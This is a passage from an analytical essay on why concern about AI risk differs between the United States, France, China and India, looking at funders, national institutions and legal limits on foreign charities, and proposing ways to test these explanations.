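Many of those organisations are American, including the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute. Coefficient Giving, a San Francisco foundation known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, has been the field's largest philanthropic funder and has funded the Center for AI Safety. Most of the foundation's own money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Journalists in Washington can get comments on extinction risk from people whose job is to provide them.

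In France, CeSIA does similar work, but it competes for attention with much larger institutions that have other priorities. Public spending on French AI also gives companies, laboratories and officials a reason to keep talking about sovereignty.

Foreign donors can't easily change this balance in China or India. Since 2017, foreign non-profits working in China have had to find an official Chinese sponsor and register with the police. Indian charities need the Home Ministry's permission to accept foreign money. In China, this leaves state-backed laboratories, universities and a few groups such as Concordia AI to speak about catastrophe, and none of them can safely campaign against the government. In India, the best-known independent groups grew out of disputes over privacy, internet access and welfare, so they had the contacts and experience to take up facial recognition.

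This account is plausible, but it mostly matches organisations to opinions that were already known. A list of organisations also leaves out their budgets. One well-funded institute may have more influence than ten small groups, and a government can spend more on evaluating AI in a year than all the charities in the country.

Worry about catastrophe may also attract funding rather than result from it. Donors who fear losing control of AI will naturally fund research near the people who build it. The researchers they fund may have been worried long before they received a grant, and some computer scientists who don't depend on these donors also warn about extinction. To test whether funding makes a difference, a researcher could count how often French newspapers quoted someone on catastrophe before and after CeSIA began work, and do the same for a similar country without a new institute. A rise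 in France alone would suggest that funding a group changes who gets heard.

Funding also explains public opinion poorly. France has far fewer organisations working on extinction than the United States, yet French adults are about as likely as Americans to see a danger. The location of funding may therefore mainly affect who speaks at hearings and drafts laws.

### How far emphasis explains the differences

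The emphasis explanation is strongest where we can name the institution that carried a past concern into the present. The CNIL acts on French surveillance because a law requires it to. Because of an earlier fight over identity cards, India's courts can consider whether facial recognition is proportionate. China's regulators inherited a plan that included surveillance of the public among AI's uses, and censorship prevents most public debate about it. Differences in expertise or distance from the leading laboratories would not have predicted these particular concerns.

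The explanation is still mostly a guess when applied to the public. As it predicts, French and American adults gave similar answers to a closed question about the danger. To test whether they name different dangers in their own words, researchers would need to ask both groups the same open question in the same month.

The Indian trust figures also show how easily the explanation can fit any result. Indians trust the United States, and one can explain that by trade, migration and a shared suspicion of China. If they had distrusted it, one could easily have pointed to colonial rule and the Cold War instead.

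Researchers could avoid this problem by writing down their predictions before the poll, for example that French people will mention surveillance or dependence on foreign companies at least twice as often as Americans do. If people in both countries then gave similar answers, history and institutions would explain what French officials and campaigners argue about, but not what the French public fears.
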